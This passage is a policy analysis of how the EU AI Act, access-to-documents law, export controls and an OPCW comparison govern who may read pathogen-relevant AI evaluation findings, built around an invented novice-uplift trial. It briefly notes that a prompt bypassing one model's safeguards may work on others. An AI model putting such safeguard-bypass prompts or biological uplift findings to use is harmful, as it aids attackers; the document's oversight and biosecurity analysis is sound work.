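An earlier case concerned documents about the Commission's original proposal for the Act. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) records that the Commission identified 14 documents, refused access to two and released only parts of others. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission gave wide access to the disputed documents and withheld limited passages to protect the EU's position in trade negotiations.

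In 2025, when applicants asked the Commission to review a refusal, it gave wider access to about two-thirds of the documents. A first refusal to disclose a biological finding may therefore not be final, and officials would need to record their security reasons well enough for a colleague to apply them months later.

### Requests to national authorities

A national authority that holds a copy must answer requests under its own country's law. Germany's freedom-of-information act has exceptions for public security and for information covered by a legal duty of confidentiality, so the Federal Network Agency could invoke Article 78 directly. Ireland's act requires public bodies to refuse a record if EU law prohibits its disclosure. These provisions should protect a dangerous transcript, but officials and courts in each country would decide separately how much of the surrounding report to release.

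Regulation 1049/2001 offers limited help with coordination. If a national authority receives a request for a document that originated with an EU institution, it must consult the institution unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed. This rule would apply to the AI Office's own assessment of a Model Report, but would not clearly apply to the report itself, which originates with a company.

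An applicant could therefore send the same request to several authorities and compare the replies. If one authority redacted the task descriptions and another redacted the scores, the two versions together might reveal most of the document. The AI Office could prevent this by sending national authorities a version it had already redacted, or by agreeing with them in advance which parts to withhold.

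### Foreign regulators

No confidentiality arrangement of the kind Article 78(5) requires for sharing AI Act files with foreign regulators appears to be public. Uuk relayed a Financial Times report from November 2026 that the Commission was renewing its push for a global AI pact, having so far failed to win over Donald Trump. Henna Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A political pact would not satisfy Article 78(5) unless it or a separate agreement covered confidentiality.

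An arrangement for sharing biological findings with foreign regulators would need to settle who may read a document, whether the recipient may pass it to an intelligence service, how quickly the recipient must report a leak, and whether the foreign country's freedom-of-information law applies. A promise to protect business secrets would not settle most of these questions.

Without an arrangement, the AI Office could pass on information that is not confidential, such as a result that the provider has published. It could also ask the provider to contact the foreign regulator directly, which would be quicker if the regulator were in the provider's home country. Neither option would help much if the Office had found a serious biological risk through its own evaluation and the provider disputed it. The Office might then want to send a warning under Article 78(4) containing only its conclusion.

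The rules are less demanding for private advisers abroad than for foreign regulators. Article 8 of Regulation 2026/1755 does not require an accused provider's lawyers and experts to work in the EU, and many leading providers are American. An adviser in Washington could therefore read another laboratory's unredacted biological results after accepting the Commission's terms. A US regulator could receive those results only after its government had made a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission or a member state.

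## Whether this circle suits pathogen-relevant findings

Suppose a provider recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and gives them the same biological task. Twenty may use only the internet, and two succeed. The other twenty may also use the provider's new model with its safeguards off, and nine succeed. The provider adds safeguards, releases the model and, as a signatory to the Code of Practice, sends the AI Office a Model Report.

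The verdict in this invented report is that the model substantially raises novices' success. The task description explains which stages the model helped with and where people still failed. The test record contains the conversations and the graders' notes.

### Who could read the finding

The table shows the most detailed part of the finding that could lawfully reach each reader. Many would receive less.

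| Reader | Most detailed level | Duty | What depends on discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff | Test record (samples and revealing transcripts) | Article 78, professional secrecy, the Commission's security rules | Whether anyone marks or classifies the samples |
| Panel rapporteur and two contributors | Test record | The same, plus a signed declaration | How much the Office shows them |
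| The other 57 panel members | Task description, if the panel considers an alert | The same | How much the rapporteur puts in the draft |
| Article 92 experts | Test record, including their own new results | Article 78, professional secrecy | Which security protocols count as appropriate |
| AI Board | Some of the task description | Article 78 | How much the Office puts in its briefing |
| National authority | Task description, or the test record if the provider files them together | Article 78 and national law | Whether the authority really needs the documents |
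| An accused competitor's outside advisers | Test record | Terms set by the Commission | Whether an official puts the report on the file |
| Foreign regulator | Test record, if the Commission sends it | A confidentiality arrangement | Whether protection abroad is adequate |
| The public | Verdict | None | How well an official redacts the rest |

Nearly everyone in the table must keep the finding confidential, but few have detailed rules on how to handle it. Only a panel rapporteur who requests a provider's documents has to justify the level of detail. In this example, the rapporteur might never need to make this request, because the AI Office already has the Model Report.

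The task description depends most on individual judgement. The rapporteur, the official briefing the Board and the official answering a public request would each have to decide how much detail turns a harmless summary into useful guidance for an attacker, and they could easily decide differently.

The test record has fewer potential readers, but the provider may have little say over who they are. Under the European Commission's rules on fining proceedings, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. If this rule covers a Model Report sent under the voluntary Code, the provider that sent it has weaker grounds for objecting to that access.

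### The case for fewer readers

Each extra copy of the transcripts makes a leak more likely. If each body holding a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, then with 28 holders, the highest plausible number for a Model Report, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 25%.

The 1% figure is invented, and the real risk of a leak varies between holders. If 27 of the 28 had a 0.1% chance of a leak and the last had a 10% chance, the combined risk would be about 12%. Without the weakest holder's copy, it would be less than 3%. Uneven security among national authorities may therefore matter more than their number. Article 78 does not require anyone to check an authority's cybersecurity before sending it a file.

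The tests for panel requests and file access are also based on commercial harm, not danger to the public. A conversation in which a novice asks a model for help has almost no commercial value, so if the tests are read literally, this most dangerous part of the finding would be among the easiest to share.

Biosecurity researchers already restrict their own most detailed results. Götting and colleagues (2025) published the scores of AI models and human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test but did not publicly release the full set of questions. SecureBio is adapting this test for the Commission.

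In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported a weakness in the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They first told the companies privately and gave them time to fix it, then published the findings without the most sensitive data. Researchers who want that data must apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which checks who they are and why they need it. The data is divided into tiers by how hazardous it is.

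Both examples support keeping test records within a narrow circle, but Wittmann and colleagues also shared the problem widely among the people who could fix it. A rule that only minimised the number of readers would have excluded the DNA companies.

### The case for more readers

In the invented trial, the difference between two successes and nine looks convincing, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the model made no difference (Fisher's exact test). But if the graders had wrongly passed two of the nine, the correct comparison would be two against seven, and the probability would rise to about 13%. The evidence that the model made a difference would then be much weaker, and only someone who had read the test record could find the mistake.

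McCaslin and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. They wanted companies to publish enough about their tests for outsiders to judge how rigorous the tests were. If more people read the reports, someone would be more likely to notice a small sample or an unsuitable comparison group.

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that outside researchers should be able to report flaws in AI models safely, and that the reports should reach every company the flaws affect. A prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards may work on others. If the AI Office kept such a prompt to itself, other providers would not know to fix the same weakness.

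Secrecy could also hide an authority's own failures. If the AI Office misread the trial and took no action, the small group of officials responsible for the mistake would also hold the evidence. Gauci made a related argument about companies. He wanted a presumption in favour of disclosure to regulators, so that a company would have to show a specific and proportionate harm before withholding anything.

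One reply to Gauci is that companies are poor judges of harm to other people. But he distinguished disclosure to a regulator from disclosure to the public, and considered the Act's failure to do so one of its main faults. His argument supports giving the AI Office the full test record, but does not require the Office to pass it on to 27 countries.

The argument that regulators must be able to act across borders also supports less sharing than it may seem to, because only the Commission can order measures against a general-purpose model. In urgent cases involving serious damage to health, it can keep a model off the market before opening fining proceedings if there appears to be an infringement. The Commission can do this without giving national authorities the transcripts, but a national authority may need the task description if a company in its country sells a laboratory assistant built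 on the model.

On balance, the circle is too wide for test records and about right for verdicts. Checking the graders' work takes one or two competent people who had no part in the original assessment, and sharing the records more widely would add risk without improving the check much. The disagreement over task descriptions is harder to resolve, because they can help other regulators and providers protect people but can also save an attacker time.

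### Health and biosecurity bodies

The AI Act gives equality bodies a route to a model's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but it gives no such route to bodies that deal with epidemics or biological weapons. The European Commission's summary of the scientific panel's expertise lists cyber offence as a separate area but does not mention biology, although at least two members specialise in biosecurity.

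The easiest body to reach is the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), which prepares the EU for health crises, for example by securing vaccines and treatments. The Commission created it in 2021 as one of its own departments. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so its officials could send HERA the finding without it leaving the Commission, provided HERA's staff had a need to know. But the Act does not require the Office to tell HERA anything, even when a provider reports an outbreak.

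The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control is a separate EU agency. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to exchange information but does not mention EU agencies, so the AI Office would probably need another legal basis to send the centre a confidential transcript. It could more easily send a warning containing only the verdict.

Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, the Commission and national health authorities also use the Early Warning and Response System to alert each other to serious cross-border threats to health, including deliberate releases and natural outbreaks. The system suits an outbreak that has begun or seems imminent. A trial showing that novices could succeed with a model's help would be hard to fit into its criteria, because no threat to health has emerged yet.

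National arrangements vary. Denmark, for example, has a Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness that licenses work with dangerous biological materials. Member states may give such a body a role in enforcing the AI Act, but the Act does not require it. A telecoms regulator that received the task description would have to decide whether to consult a biosecurity agency and whether national law allowed it.

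The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation, would fill part of this gap by creating an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 independent experts, whose tasks would include monitoring what AI models can do in biology. If the group suspected that a model covered by the AI Act posed a biological systemic risk, it would have to inform the scientific panel, which could then issue a qualified alert. For models outside the AI Act, such as some specialised biological tools, the group could alert the Commission and the member states directly.

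The proposal provides for the group to pass information to the panel but does not give the group access to the AI Office's files. The two bodies would have to liaise "where appropriate", but this would not entitle the group to see documents. In the invented case, the group's 25 experts might never hear about the trial, although they would be well placed to judge it. A few of them could read the test record if the AI Office appointed them as Article 92 experts.

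Suppliers of sensitive biotechnology products would have to report suspicious orders within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police. The provisions on misuse do not connect these reports to the AI Act. If an AI provider closed the account of someone seeking dangerous help and a supplier refused an order from the same person, perhaps no one would connect the two events.

The European Commission's proposal also treats some information as hazardous in itself. Its definition of biosecurity includes protecting "critical relevant information" from people who intend to misuse it. Under the proposal, DNA synthesis machines would have to check for dangerous sequences, and manufacturers could not store the list of those sequences on the machine unencrypted or in a form users could extract. Article 78 has no comparable rule for a model's test record.

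These provisions are not yet law. Health ministers held a first policy debate on the proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. A companion directive, whose scope includes genetically modified microorganisms, is further ahead. Parliament has adopted its position on the rules for these microorganisms, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission are due to begin on 7 December, according to *GM microbes* (2026) by the campaign group Save Our Seeds.

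### The chemical-weapons comparison

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with a similar problem since 1997. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, so its files contain both trade secrets and information relevant to weapons. The Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the main rules, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy adds detail.

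The policy has three levels. Information is OPCW Restricted if its disclosure would be prejudicial, OPCW Protected if it would cause substantial damage, and OPCW Highly Protected if it would cause serious damage.

| Question | OPCW | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how sensitive a document is? | The member state that supplies it, or the Director-General | Nobody has to decide |
| Who may read it inside the organisation? | Staff with a need to know | Article 78 does not specify; the Commission's own rules require a need to know |
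| What happens before staff get access? | They sign a secrecy agreement; the state concerned gets at least 30 days' notice of a proposed clearance | Panel members sign a declaration; the provider gets no notice |
| Where are the most sensitive papers kept? | Some may stay locked up at the inspected site | Providers must send them to the AI Office |
| Must recipients explain how they handle information? | Yes, states must do so on request | Only panel rapporteurs and Article 92 experts face a check |
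| Who investigates a suspected breach? | The Director-General, who must act if a state alleges one | The Act does not specify |

The OPCW's secrecy agreements last for five years after a staff member leaves. The Director-General can discipline staff and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between the OPCW and a member state, though it appears never to have had a case. The EU's rules are stricter because professional secrecy has no end date and victims can claim damages from the EU, whereas the Annex excludes the OPCW's liability for breaches by its staff.

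The OPCW's record is mixed. In April 2018, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its Wi-Fi from a car parked near its headquarters in The Hague. The attempt failed, but it shows that a determined state can target a small international body.

The following year, internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General ordered an inquiry, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. People who publicised the documents argued that managers had suppressed evidence against the official conclusion that a chlorine attack had probably taken place. The OPCW stood by that conclusion.

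The Douma case supports both sides of the argument about readers. Detailed rules did not prevent insiders from leaking, and both inspectors had left by the time the inquiry reported, which limited the possible sanctions. But the OPCW had a procedure for finding out what had happened, and it published the outcome. The dispute also suggests that an organisation that tightly restricts access to its evidence needs a trusted way for dissenting experts to be heard, or some may go to the press.

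The OPCW would be an imperfect model for pathogen-relevant findings. Under the Annex, confidentiality depends on whether disclosure would damage the member state concerned or the working of the Convention, and any information can be released with that state's consent. Like EU trade-secret law, the Annex gives the owner of the information a decisive role. The AI Office could usefully copy the OPCW's markings, notice of access and breach inquiries, but it would still need its own test for danger to the public.

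### Export controls

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its list includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the technology required to develop or produce them. Emailing controlled technology to someone outside the EU, or giving them online access to it, counts as an export and normally requires a licence from a national authority.

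The verdict would almost certainly not be controlled technology, because it contains no specific information needed to produce anything. Most task descriptions would probably fall outside the controls for the same reason. A transcript might be covered if it contained information specific to producing a listed agent, but the controls exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research. A provider could argue that its model had only repeated published work, though an exemption would be harder to justify if the model had combined scattered facts into a usable plan.

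If the transcripts were covered, the controls would affect several of the readers in the table. The AI Office might need a licence to send them to a foreign regulator, or to let a panel member in the United States or an accused company's adviser in Washington read them online. It is unclear how this would work, because the Regulation was written for companies and researchers who apply to their national authority, not for the Commission.

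Export controls would do little to limit sharing inside the EU. Except for a short list of the most sensitive items, member states may generally send each other dual-use items without a licence. A transcript could therefore go from Brussels to national authorities in Dublin, Rome and Bonn without an export check, even if sending it to an expert in Boston required one.

American export controls could matter more for the first transfer, from a US provider to the AI Office. If they barred a company from sending certain transcripts abroad without a licence, the company might rely on the Code's exception for redactions that national security laws require, but it is debatable whether an export rule counts as a national security law. The company could avoid that dispute by applying for a licence, though the Office might then have to wait for the evidence.

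### What the AI Office could do without new legislation

The simplest remedy is to give most readers, including the Board and most of the panel, a summary without transcripts. The panel could add this to its rules of procedure, which must already include confidentiality rules.

The drawback is that these readers would depend on whoever wrote the summary. In the invented trial, a summary would probably include nine successes and omit two doubtful grades. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking one of the two contributors to independently check the rapporteur's reading of the test record. SecureBio's contract also includes quality assurance, so the Office might be able to use SecureBio's specialists for a second check.

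The Office could also let people read the test record only on secure premises. The European Commission already allows this for an accused company's advisers, and its rules require "secure means" of access for panel members, which could include a reading room. Gauci suggested that levies on industry could pay for such facilities.

Reading rooms would slow thorough checking. Panel members have other jobs and live in many countries, so a specialist might have time for only one visit. A reader could check 40 grades by hand in a day or two, but could not easily analyse thousands of transcripts without suitable software. The Office would have to install that software on the secure computers or accept a shallower review.

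Classifying a biological annex would bring firmer rules on storage and onward sharing. RESTRICTED would be the most practical starting level, because a higher one could exclude the panel's two known biosecurity specialists and leave the Office with fewer people able to find mistakes in the annex.

Keeping a list of named readers would take little effort and would help investigators trace a leak. The rules already require an accused company to name its advisers in advance, and a rapporteur's request to a provider must name the contributors. The Office could keep a similar list for every biological test record and include its own staff on it. It would have to protect the list, because an attacker could use it to choose targets, and name substitutes so that a reader's absence did not delay an urgent case. The members of a short list may also share the same assumptions, so the Office should include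 at least one person from outside the team that made the first assessment.

It would probably be best to give most readers a summary and a short list of named readers a RESTRICTED annex, which they would read on the Office's systems. Reading on secure premises would be worth the delay for the most dangerous transcripts and for an accused company's advisers.

These measures would not control what a national authority obtains directly from a provider under Article 53. The AI Office could ask providers to keep the test record separate from the technical documentation, and could agree with national authorities that requests for transcripts should go through the Office. An authority could refuse, and might have good reason to if it thought the Office was overlooking a danger.
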